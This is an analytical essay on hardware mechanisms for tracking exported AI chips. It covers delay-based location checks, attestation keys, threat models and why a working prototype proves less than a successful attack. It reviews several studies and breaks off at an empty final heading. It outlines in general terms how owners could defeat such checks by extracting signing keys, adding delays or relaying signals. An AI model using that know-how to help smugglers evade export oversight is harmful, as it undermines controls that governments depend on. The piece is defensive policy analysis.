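# Working prototypes and successful attacks as evidence about hardware oversight of AI

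## Hardware oversight of AI chips and the two kinds of demonstration

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into AI chips, or attached to them, that report or limit where the chips are or what their owners do with them. American policymakers mainly want to use them to check whether exported chips stay where the exporter sent them. Observers disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a bill in the US Congress that would require location checks on exported AI chips, states that "Working prototypes already exist on Nvidia H100 chips." (Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and the H100 is one of its data-centre processors.) The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade group, opposes the bill. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president called the mechanisms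 that the bill would mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Both statements could be true, at least as far as "untested" goes, because a mechanism can run correctly for engineers who want it to work before anyone has tried to defeat it.

### What the mechanisms are for

Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (CSET and Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. (CSET is a think tank at Georgetown University.) The estimate is rough because researchers have to infer the total from the schemes that investigators and journalists have uncovered. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at any of these sales.

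Inspectors who visit a data centre learn only what is there that day. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from another Washington think tank, recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, installed 2,400 chips in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. If the chips could have reported their location, officials could have kept checking it after the inspection.

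The more ambitious use of hardware oversight is arms control. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that governments that reach an agreement on frontier AI will need ways to check compliance that neither side can evade, and that hardware might provide some of them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) see export controls as a place to try such methods first, where they would be somewhat useful immediately.

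A mechanism could cover more than a chip's location. CNAS also describes a cap on the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, which would stop a buyer from assembling a cluster big enough to train a leading model. It also describes a licence that runs down as the chip computes, with the chip slowing or stopping when the licence runs out. O'Gara and colleagues discuss signed reports on how much computation a training run used. But country-level location verification is the one CNAS picked out as ready for immediate use.

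Some consumer devices already have features of this general kind. iPhones block unauthorised applications, and some video games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. CNAS warns, however, that manufacturers do not usually design these commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the device.

### Attestation, threat models and tampering

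Most of the proposals depend on *attestation*, a chip's cryptographically signed statement of its identity and state. The chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging it requires the secret key. H100 chips already do this. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* describes how to check that every processor in a server is running in the expected mode and configuration. Cloud providers use attestation to protect the integrity of their customers' work.

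Using the same feature for oversight changes the *threat model*, meaning the designers' assumptions about who the opponents are and what access, skill and money they have. As O'Gara and colleagues point out, chip security has historically protected the user's secrets from other people. A regulator who wants to know where a chip is has to treat the user as a possible attacker, one who owns the chip and can work on it in private for as long as they like.

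How hard the owner will try varies a lot. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from an earlier CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers:

- *Minimally adversarial* opponents spend little on attacks and are very averse to being caught. An American technology company would be typical.
- *Covertly adversarial* opponents will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. Shell companies that buy on behalf of someone else belong here.
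- *Openly adversarial* opponents spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. The usual example is a hostile state or its intelligence services.

A mechanism that is good enough against a risk-averse American company may be worthless against an intelligence agency, so calling it "secure" means little without specifying the attacker.

The terms for protection against tampering also depend on the opponent. *Tamper-proof* hardware withstands all interference, an ideal that real devices only approach, so O'Gara and colleagues define it relative to the capabilities and budget of the relevant attackers. *Tamper-resistant* hardware is too expensive for some of those attackers to defeat, but not all. *Tamper-evident* hardware leaves traces of interference that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, but it does not prevent the interference. It helps only if someone eventually inspects it,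 and it deters only an owner who minds being found out. It is therefore much better suited to a covert opponent than to an open one.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Satellite positioning may seem the obvious way to find a chip, but the signals often do not reach the inside of a data centre, and the owner can falsify them. Most attention has gone instead to *delay-based location verification* (also called ping-based), which bounds a chip's distance from servers at known places by timing its signed replies. Brass and Aarne worked out the case for it in 2024 in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. An unsigned implementation plan with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, goes through the practical steps, which come down to roughly this:

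1. Whoever runs the scheme sets up servers, known as landmarks, at known locations, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
2. A landmark sends the chip a fresh challenge, so that a stored answer will not do.
3. The chip signs its response with its secret key and returns it. In most servers an ordinary processor handles the network traffic for the AI chip, and it should only pass signed messages along.
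4. The landmark checks the signature and reads the elapsed time off its own clock.
5. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because passing congestion can only lengthen a reply.
6. The landmark converts that time into a maximum distance, which draws a circle around it. Several landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where the circles overlap.
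7. The operators repeat the whole process over hours or days before anyone acts on a suspicious reading.

The conversion in step 6 is simple. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a reply arrives 10 ms after the challenge went out. The signal had to go there and back, so it had 5 ms for each direction, and 5 × 200 = 1,000. The chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. In general, if *T* is the round-trip time in milliseconds and *D* the greatest possible distance in kilometres, then

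*D* = 200 × *T*/2 = 100 × *T*.

Halving the round-trip time is safe even when the outward and return routes differ, because neither route can be shorter than the straight line between the two machines.

The 200 km figure does assume that the signal travels through fibre. Radio is faster, and the absolute limit is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. Nobody can beat that limit, but using it makes every circle half as large again:

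| Round-trip time | Maximum distance, fibre speed | Maximum distance, vacuum speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |

Whether a given circle is small enough depends on the distance to the place it must exclude. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so for a landmark in Seoul to rule out Qingdao at fibre speed, the reply must arrive in less than 6 ms. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which reduces the limit to 1 ms.

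Real networks are slower than the formula assumes because traffic seldom takes the direct route. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, data sent from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km in a straight line, might travel 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. The institute puts the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai at about 356 ms. From that time, the formula correctly places the chip within 35,600 km of the server, but this rules out no location because no two points on Earth are that far apart. Based on some experiments with real landmark times, Brass and Aarne expected that a check using the stricter vacuum limit would often fail to clear honest chips, perhaps more than half the time.

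These errors can only make a chip look farther from a landmark than it is, whether they come from congestion, detours, the chip's own processing time or an owner who deliberately stalls. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby. However, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a long delay does not show that a chip is outside a forbidden region, because the machine hosting the chip can add the delay itself. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat any chip that might be in a restricted place as if it were there, so that the owner gains nothing by stalling.

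Making the estimate more precise sacrifices some of this certainty. The unsigned plan would have landmarks measure the delays between them and fit a curve relating delay to distance, set so that about 95% of the observations fall under it. This shrinks the circles, but the limit then depends on the usual speed of the public internet, so an owner with an unusually fast private connection might get around it. Schemes that use delays to guess a position, rather than only set an outer limit as the simple formula does, are even more vulnerable. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cites research from 2010 in which attackers shifted such a guess by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of escaping detection.

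As Avellar and Grunewald note, a chip can answer challenges only once somebody has installed it and connected it to a network, so the method would also not detect a diversion during shipping or warehousing until then.

### The key has to stay in the chip

Timing locates whatever device sent the answer, but only the signature ties that answer to a particular chip. The scheme therefore depends on the signing key staying in the chip. If an owner could read the key and load it into another device, that device could answer from a permitted city while the real chip worked elsewhere. The timing measurements would be accurate but would locate the wrong device. O'Gara and colleagues state that the scheme needs private keys that chip owners cannot read.

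The landmarks must also be trustworthy, because an opponent who took over enough of them could corrupt the results. But they belong to the people doing the checking, who can guard them, add more and compare their readings, while the key sits inside equipment that belongs to the party under suspicion.

One response is to protect the key better. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for more heavily protected AI hardware, observes that location verification needs only a device that can reliably attest to its own identity, but that stronger physical protection for the identity key would make the results much more trustworthy than existing chips allow. The other response is to use something harder to copy than a stored number. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* replaces the key with a physical fingerprint, a pattern of tiny timing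 differences across the parts of an individual chip. This gives a weaker guarantee, which the paper offers for hosts that cooperate.

### Prototypes and attack demonstrations

A *proof-of-concept prototype* is a first working version, built to show that a design can perform its function. For example, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a small team of data-centre security experts demonstrated ping-based location on the H100. Avellar and Grunewald describe the result as a rudimentary version of the approach. Still, the team showed that the method can run on a processor Nvidia already sells, which a diagram of the protocol could not show.

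An *attack demonstration* shows that a mechanism fails, against an opponent, to do what its backers claimed. In 2013, for example, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false satellite-positioning signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments registering anything wrong. This was a counterexample to the belief that a vessel's own navigation equipment would expose a false position. A later proof of concept against satellite positioning cost its researchers about $200, so this kind of deception does not require a rich attacker. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cites both results and advises against relying on satellite positioning alone to locate AI chips.

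Think tanks, start-ups and chipmakers usually build the prototypes, while academic security researchers carry out most of the attacks. Nvidia has built optional software for data-centre operators that estimates a chip's location partly from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report relayed by TechInformed. The company plans to enable the feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than the H100's generation.

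## Why one counterexample refutes a security claim and one success does not prove it

A *feasibility claim* is the claim that engineers can build some version of a mechanism that works under stated conditions. It is *existential*, meaning that it is true if at least one such version can exist, so one working example proves it. A *security claim* is the claim that a mechanism holds against every attack by a stated class of opponents. This claim is *universal*, so a single successful attack refutes it. Failed attacks can't prove it, however many there are, because an attack nobody has tried or even thought of might succeed.

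Suppose the backers of delay-based location verification claim that an H100 in an ordinary data centre can return signed replies fast enough to place it within 1,000 km of a landmark. They can prove this by getting one chip to do it. Now suppose they claim that no shell company could make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia. Correct readings from a thousand chips whose owners weren't trying to cheat would be little evidence for this claim. If one team did it once with a shell company's resources, the claim would be false.

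The same thing in symbols: let *b* range over possible builds of a mechanism and *a* over the attacks open to the stated opponents, and let *m* be one particular mechanism. Then

- feasibility is ∃*b* Works(*b*), or "there is a build that works";
- security is ∀*a* Fails(*a*, *m*), or "every attack fails against *m*".

Denying an existential claim gives a universal one, and the reverse. "Nobody can build this" means that every build fails: ∀*b* ¬Works(*b*). "Someone can break this" means that at least one attack succeeds: ∃*a* ¬Fails(*a*, *m*). So there are four claims to keep apart:

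| Claim | Form | One working prototype | One successful attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Someone can build this" | Existential | Proves it | Does not refute it |
| "Nobody can build this" | Universal | Refutes it | Does not prove it |
| "Nobody can break this" | Universal | Does not prove it | Refutes it |
| "Someone can break this" | Existential | Does not refute it | Proves it |

A working prototype and a successful attack each show that something is possible. A prototype refutes the claim that nobody can build a device as firmly as an attack refutes the claim that nobody can break it. Attacks seem like stronger evidence only because people usually use them to refute universal claims, while they often use prototypes to support such claims, which a single example cannot prove.

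An attack or a prototype refutes a claim only if it meets the conditions in that claim. For example, an attack that needs an intelligence agency's laboratory does not refute "no shell company can break this", and a prototype that needs a private fibre line does not refute "nobody can do this over the public internet".

How much we learn from a result also depends on what people already believed. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), complain that researchers who publish attacks often fail to say which hypothesis the attack tests. Breaking a system that people thought was secure is much more informative than breaking one that everybody already distrusted. Similarly, a prototype that got an H100 to sign a message would settle nothing, because Nvidia's customers already rely on it to do that.

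Legislators often want to know something that combines an existence claim with a universal one, such as whether anyone can build a working location check that no shell company can defeat. Neither a prototype nor a successful attack can answer this. A prototype shows that one design works, but not that it resists every attack. An attack on that prototype rules out one design and leaves all the others open. Demonstrations also can't settle the opposite claim, that every location check is breakable, because refuting it would require a mechanism that somebody had shown to be unbreakable.

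### Necessary and sufficient measures

The best-known treatment of this problem is by Cormac Herley, in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), written at Microsoft Research. Most of its examples are about passwords, but the argument is general. It goes like this:

1. Let *x* be whatever protects some asset, such as the password on a bank account. Put *x* in the set *Y* if it will prevent bad outcomes, and in not-*Y* if it will not. We don't need to define a bad outcome, as long as we can recognise one when it happens.
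2. If someone predicts an event without giving a deadline, we can confirm the prediction but never refute it. However many quiet years go by, a thief may still guess the password next year.
3. So we can observe that *x* is in not-*Y*, by seeing it fail, but we can never observe that it is in *Y*. A set with this property is *untestable*.
4. Let *X* be the set of things that include some protective measure. To call the measure *sufficient* is to claim that everything in *X* is also in *Y*. We could refute this by finding something in *X* that is in not-*Y*, which means a system that had the measure and still failed. That is observable.
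5. To call the measure *necessary* is to claim that everything in *Y* is also in *X*. To refute this we would have to find something in *Y* but outside *X*, which means a system that is secure without the measure. By step 3, nobody can ever observe such a thing.

Any attack on a system that has a security measure could therefore refute the claim that the measure is enough, but no observation could refute the claim that it is indispensable. Herley says he used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not refute the advice that passwords must be longer, because anyone who believes it can reply that he has been lucky so far.

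Step 2 depends on the prediction having no deadline. "Someone will break this within three years" would be refuted if three years passed without a break. But this helps only a little, because people who protect something want it to stay protected after the deadline, and they would know only that it had been safe until then.

Step 1 is weaker for chips than for bank accounts. A bank customer notices when money disappears, but if a smuggler successfully fakes a chip's location, the regulator receives a plausible reading and notices nothing. The argument assumes that successful attacks can be observed, and in the field they may not be. This is one reason to have the system attacked by people who will report their successes.

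*Y* contains the things that *will* not fail, whereas a security claim, as used here, is about things that *cannot* fail against the stated opponents. Herley calls this smaller set *K*. Anything in *K* is also in *Y*, and *K* is just as untestable, since nobody can observe that an event is impossible. But it is easier to show that something lies outside *K* than outside *Y*. If researchers guessed Herley's retailer password with a cracking tool, they would prove that it can fail, even if no thief ever tried. Similarly, a laboratory attack on a chip refutes the claim that nobody can break it, without showing that anybody will.

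The argument is a problem for critics of hardware oversight as well as supporters. Some critics say that no location check is secure without tamper-proof hardware, which is a claim of necessity, or that someone will eventually break any such mechanism, which is a prediction with no deadline. Both claims may be true, and people with experience of hardware security have reasons to believe them, but no observation could count against either. Herley objects that such claims evade or reverse the burden of proof.

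### How protective measures pile up

The same observations tend to support both "this measure is sufficient" and "this measure is necessary", so people easily slip from the first claim to the second. Random passwords of more than 40 characters are safe against guessing, on reasonable assumptions about attackers. The claim that passwords *must* be that long is much stronger, and no evidence will ever prove it wrong.

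Herley concludes from this that the list of recommended countermeasures only grows, and mistakes on it stay there. Discovering an attack, or merely imagining one, gives researchers an argument for adding a countermeasure, but no possible observation supports removing one.

A list of security measures may become too long to follow. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a breach at one from affecting the others. But someone with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits (4,000 for the passwords and 525 for which one goes where), equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of π. There is also no good way to decide which measures to drop, because each rests on its own untested assumptions. In one survey, 231 security experts differed greatly over which advice for ordinary users mattered most.

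This could happen with AI chips. A regulator might add landmarks after one worrying demonstration, a sealed enclosure after another, and more frequent inspections after a third. Each addition might be sensible, but enclosures add to the cost of every chip and inspections cost money every year. Herley thinks that unnecessary measures do the most damage when their costs recur. A one-off effort, such as formally analysing a protocol, wastes much less if something simpler would have done.

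One way to soften a security claim is to list design goals and call a device secure if it meets them. This helps because an inspector can observe whether a device meets a goal. However, the claim that the goals are enough still fails as soon as an attacker finds a method that the list does not cover, and no observation can refute the claim that all of them are needed.

The other is to say only that a measure *improves* security. If people who use the measure suffer fewer losses than people who don't, that settles it in favour of the measure. If the two groups do equally well, though, its defenders have several replies:

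- It may be a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.
- Attackers may be using some cheaper route for now and may come back to this one later.
- The attack may be too rare to show up. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would need to follow millions of users for several years.

All of these are reasonable replies, and together they mean that no result counts against the measure.

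A claim about a security measure should state in advance the specific conditions under which the measure would make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and the difference does not appear, the claim is wrong. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because whenever an attack fails to materialise, one can say that the attacker was not motivated enough. Saying that something bad *could* happen without the measure does not help either, because that is true of anything the measure does not make impossible. Calling the measure "best practice" also gives no reason to adopt it.

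For chips, the claim "location checks are not secure without sealed enclosures" might be restated as a prediction that could turn out to be false, such as "if resellers hold chips for two years, inspectors will find copied signing keys more often among unsealed chips than sealed ones". This prediction is narrower than the original claim, and someone worried about a foreign intelligence service would want a different one.

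### Whether mathematical proof escapes the problem

The argument so far concerns observation, but mathematicians can prove universal claims without it. They proved Pythagoras's theorem for every right-angled triangle without measuring them all. The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk, whom Herley and van Oorschot quote, argues that no measurement or simulation can show that attacks on a cryptographic scheme are infeasible, and that only a formal mathematical model can.

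Some working software has been proved secure against a defined class of attacks. *seL4* (2013), by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, gives such a proof for the seL4 *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls what each program may do with the machine. It proves that a suitably configured kernel limits the flow of information. If the configuration forbids one group of programs to learn another group's private data, the first group cannot learn it. The proof holds even if every program on the machine is malicious, all of them work together, and the attacker knows all the code. It covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C, and a computer checked every step. The proof took about 51 person-months, on top of roughly 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the code meets its specification.

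While working on the proof, the team also found potential leaks that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team ruled them out by restricting how the system may be configured.

In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. This affects how long later operations take, and a malicious program on the same machine can sometimes use the timing differences to infer another program's secrets. Secrets could therefore leak from a machine running seL4. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, concludes that Spectre violated seL4's proved guarantee of confidentiality, and uses it to show how a requirement can go unrecognised until an attacker exploits its absence.

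Murray and colleagues proved that seL4 does not leak information through stored data, provided the hardware behaves as their model describes. They left timing out of the proof and listed timing leaks that they knew the kernel had, including leaks through caches, the small fast memories that programs on a processor share. Spectre refuted a broader claim that someone might take from the words "proved secure", namely that programs on a real machine running seL4 cannot learn each other's secrets. It did not refute the theorem, which is still in use. Proofcraft, a company that works on seL4, has since extended the confidentiality proof to 64-bit Arm processors, according to the announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

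seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumption that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak, and adds that the developers know it does not. The confidentiality result therefore holds only for the channels in the model.

Murray and colleagues give three reasons why attacks have broken systems with published security proofs. The proof may contain a logical error, its assumptions may be unrealistic, or the property it establishes may be weaker than people thought. Computer checking makes a logical error very unlikely in seL4's proof, and Spectre is mainly an example of the third problem. An older example comes from the competition to choose a new US encryption standard in the late 1990s, where the designers of a candidate cipher called DFC offered a proof that it resisted certain forms of attack within a mathematical model. The *Status Report on the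 First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes how other researchers then attacked reduced versions of the cipher using methods outside the model. The designers conceded that provable security is no panacea outside its domain, though they still thought it added something.

Herley and van Oorschot argue that a proof gives certainty about a mathematical system, but whether a real machine matches that system is an empirical question that deduction can't settle. They still see a use for proofs, because a good one "concentrates doubt on the assumptions", so an evaluator has a short list to examine instead of thousands of lines of code.

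Herley's reply divides the assumptions into two kinds. Some are about what attackers *cannot* do, such as solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. If one of these is wrong, a successful attack will reveal it. Others are about what attackers *can* do, such as get hold of a company's file of scrambled passwords. These can't be refuted, because an attacker who has not done something yet might still do it. Proofs that a measure is sufficient rest on the first kind, while proofs that a measure is necessary need the second, so a claim of necessity remains irrefutable even with a proof. But a proof can make a claim of sufficiency much more precise, which is often enough. For example, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret over a public line, comes with a proof that it is secure if certain mathematical problems are hard, and nobody has to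 show that it is the only way.

For AI chips, the weak point would probably be the hardware assumptions. Murray and colleagues had in mind a physically secured machine with trusted hardware, and seL4's current assumptions include hardware that nobody has tampered with. A regulator cannot assume either about a chip in the suspected party's building. A proof about the chip's software could still be valuable, since it would rule out many cheaper attacks. But it would not show that the owner cannot physically get at the key, and people would have to test that claim by trying to do so.

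### Improving claims through counterexamples

Böhme draws on two philosophers to explain what security research is for if neither observation nor proof can establish that a real system is secure. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation could refute it, and that scientists make progress by finding out which of their conjectures are false. Imre Lakatos extended the idea to mathematics, where it might seem not to apply.

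Lakatos's main example is Euler's rule that, for solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube fits the rule, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The pupils in Lakatos's imaginary classroom use exceptions like this one to find unstated assumptions about solids in the proof, which they then write into the theorem.

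Böhme would treat security claims in the same way. Researchers look for evidence that a system is insecure despite the method meant to protect it. When they find some, they repair both the system and the method, then start looking again. He compares the methods to a fishing net that will always let some fish through, which is a reason to keep mending it, but still catches plenty in the meantime. He agrees with Herley and van Oorschot that a formal guarantee may not hold for the real system but, unlike them, thinks each counterexample can bring the formal model closer to that system.

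What happened after Spectre supports him up to a point, because the counterexample led to a better claim, but the work has taken more than eight years so far. The seL4 researchers have defined a stronger property, *time protection*, under which programs cannot leak information through the timing effects of the processor's internal state, and they are now trying to prove that the kernel enforces it. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that this enforcement depends on new hardware. Earlier tests on common x86 and Arm processors had found that on some of them, software could not clear certain internal state or switch off the feature that used it, so some leaks were impossible to close. A research processor now has the missing features, but the proof is unfinished, and a speaker at the seL4 Summit (2026) was still setting out the next steps for it.

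Repeated repair offers limited reassurance because it does not show how many flaws remain. Böhme himself points out that Manfred Paul broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge in a 2024 hacking contest, after decades of their makers following more or less this procedure. The procedure is also open to Herley's objection about accumulation, since each round adds a protection without removing any.

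Fixing security flaws as they are found works only if someone can make the repair. Browser makers can send a fix to billions of users over the internet. Software can fix some chip flaws too, but a flaw in the circuits may last until somebody replaces the chip, and an owner who was exploiting the flaw would have no reason to hand the chip back.

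## What a working prototype establishes

When people say that a prototype of a location check "works", they could mean at least five different things:

1. *Function.* The method gives the right answer under conditions that its designers chose. A simulation may be enough to show this.
2. *Real hardware.* The method runs on the equipment that people would actually use, such as an H100 in an ordinary server.
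3. *Accuracy.* Someone has compared its answers with the truth and counted how often, and by how much, they are wrong.
4. *Scale.* It keeps working, at a tolerable cost, for many thousands of chips in different buildings and on different networks.
5. *Resistance.* It keeps working when a stated class of opponents tries to make it fail.

Success at one stage of testing is weak evidence of success at the next, because each stage brings new ways to fail. Real hardware adds delays that a simulation left out. A handful of correct readings probably won't reveal an error that happens once in fifty checks. A large fleet includes odd chips and bad networks that a small sample missed. Opponents also look for conditions that nobody tested.

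### From simulations to real chips

Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, propose putting a 5G radio in the same package as the AI chip, so that its timed replies never pass through the owner's server. They simulated the design and found a gap of 2.60 ms between the fastest honest reply and the slowest reply the check would accept. At 100 km per millisecond, an owner could use that gap to hide about 260 km of extra fibre. The simulated check caught every attempt to relay signals from 300 km away.

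This is evidence only that the design works. The team built no hardware, and the simulator lacked two of the 5G features that the design specifies. The simulated base station served a single chip, whereas a real one might serve thousands.

The H100 demonstration used real hardware, but public accounts contain hardly any numbers. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration's landmarks were servers on Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service. Neither Transformer nor the Center for AI Safety Action Fund names the developers or reports how many chips they tested, at what distances, or how often the answer was wrong. The fund says that the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km), which requires a reply within 0.8 ms by the formula *D* = 100 × *T*. But it gives this range as a property of the method, not as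 a result from an H100.

More detail comes from a funder that wanted a better version. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* is a call for research, now closed, from an organisation that advises donors. In it, Longview Philanthropy lists the gaps in an "initial prototype" of ping-based location, which is probably the same one:

- The prototype trusted the server's ordinary processor, which belongs to the chip's owner.
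- Someone still had to assess whether an owner could extract the signing key.
- Someone also had to find out how accurate the estimates would be if an owner manipulated the delays.
- Replies needed to be faster, for example under 5 ms, which corresponds to 500 km.

So the public accounts support the first two findings, function and real hardware, but not the other three.

Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless rate the method's effectiveness as "High", which they define as difficult to evade even for well-resourced buyers with links to a state. They acknowledge that owners can evade the method, but expect a registry of chips and a dense network of landmarks to make evasion harder. They say their ratings reflect their own judgment rather than testing. Their rating may be right, but the H100 demonstration provides almost no support for it.

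### Measuring accuracy

For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, researchers rented five Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) and located two of them using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices hosted mostly by volunteers. For a B200, one of the newer Blackwell chips, 169 devices responded. The researchers discarded one because its reported time was physically impossible given its registered position. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its advertised data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations.

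For an older V100, the result was 270 km. The difference came mainly from the landmarks. The B200 could be placed within 79 km of its nearest useful landmark, but the V100 only within 298 km. An earlier attempt to locate a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia used only 30 landmarks and could not rule out Reykjavik. Accuracy at one site therefore may not hold at another, and O'Gara and colleagues list accuracy in the regions around restricted countries as an open question.

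The devices also timed replies from a network port on the host computer, not from the GPU itself, so the timing does not identify the GPU. The paper relies on a separate fingerprint for that.

Researchers tested similar methods on ordinary computers long before anyone applied them to AI chips. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, in *CPV*, a paper from 2015, describe Client Presence Verification, a way to check a claimed location on the internet. It goes like this:

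1. Three trusted servers form a triangle around the place where a client says it is.
2. They estimate the delays between themselves and the client, and treat these as lengths.
3. The client and each pair of servers make a smaller triangle. If the client is inside the big triangle, the areas of the three small ones add up to the area of the big one. If it is outside, they add up to more.
4. Internet delays are noisy, so the servers allow some tolerance, repeat the measurement many times and accept the claim if enough rounds pass.

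The team tried this in 2013 on 80 machines in the United States and Canada, using 34 triangles that ranged from about the size of Maryland to about the size of Spain. The scheme wrongly rejected 2% of the 146 honest claims and wrongly accepted 1.1% of the 2,301 false ones.

Those rates hold only after the researchers excluded honest clients that were closer to an edge of their triangle than a tenth of that edge's length. With all clients included, the scheme rejected 12.3% of honest claims and accepted 9% of false ones. The exclusion is defensible, since an operator who knows where a client should be can choose a triangle with that place well inside it, but this requires servers in the right places.

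The team also chose the tolerance and the pass mark for each triangle using the same clients on which it calculated the error rates. Each triangle had only about four honest clients on average (146/34), so the settings may fit those machines too well, and the error rates would probably be higher for new clients.

### False alarms in a large fleet

Even the better rate would be a problem at scale. Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 chips, all of them where they should be, with a 2% false-rejection rate. Each check will flag

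0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 honest chips.

At 12.3%, the check would flag 12,300 chips. If there were also 100 smuggled chips and the check missed 1.1% of them, it would catch about 99, but investigators would have to find these among roughly 2,100 flagged chips, about 95% of which were not smuggled.

Repeating the check helps a lot if the errors are independent. Requiring a chip to fail twice in a row would reduce the 2,000 false alarms to 0.02² × 100,000 = 40. However, some errors persist. In the 2013 tests, the error rates levelled off after 10 to 20 of the 600 rounds. Three machines had exceptionally high delays that the team could not explain, and a chip on a connection like that might fail every time.

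O'Gara and colleagues list false alarms and scaling to millions of chips among the unsolved problems of location checks. A demonstration on one H100 would not have revealed either problem.

*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) reports the largest test of a timing scheme. Kohls and Diaz worked with Nym, an anonymity network that sends users' traffic through a series of volunteer and commercial relay machines. The relays time each other in randomly chosen pairs, without trusted landmarks, and publish the results so that anyone can work out where each relay must be. When the paper came out, 3,460 relays had installed software that included VerLoc and were running it twice a day.

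The median error was 60 km on the live network and 103 km in a simulation with less favourable conditions. In that simulation, the scheme identified the correct country 92% of the time. For export controls, the country matters more than the distance, and an 8% error rate would be high.

Kohls and Diaz also tested VerLoc against opponents, but only in simulation. It filtered out false timings when up to 20% of the relays were malicious, and an opponent needed more than 30% of them to get a fake location accepted. These figures are little evidence about AI chips, because the threat model is different. In VerLoc, the opponents are a minority of the measuring machines. With AI chips, a regulator would own all the landmarks, but a smuggler would control the chip, its server and its internet connection.

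### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to avoid relying on a secret key, which an owner might extract. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units reach the counter, and that order is the chip's fingerprint.

The regulator would record fingerprints for each chip before it is sold. Each challenge would include a number, called a seed, that changes the race and therefore the fingerprint, so the owner could not replay an old answer.

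The researchers tested the identification but not the location check. They rented 24 H200 chips (a successor to the H100) and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They treated eight of every ten runs as the registered record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They matched single runs correctly 98.8% of the time, and 100% of the time when they used the better match from a pair of runs.

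Here is how far each of the prototypes got:

| Prototype | Function | Real hardware | Accuracy | Scale | Resistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 demonstration | Yes | H100 | No figures in public accounts | Not shown | Not shown |
| *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* | Yes | Five rented GPUs | 44 km and 270 km, one machine each | Not shown | Offered for cooperative hosts |
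| Tee and Happel | Identification only | 24 H200s | 98.8% to 100% correct matches | Not shown | Not shown |
| Abdou and colleagues | Yes | Ordinary computers | 2% and 1.1% errors, or 12.3% and 9% with all clients | 80 machines | False claims, without manipulated delays |
| Kohls and Diaz | Yes | Ordinary servers | 60 km median error | Thousands of machines | In simulation |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | In simulation | None | In simulation | Not shown | Relays, in simulation |

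### What a perfect score is worth

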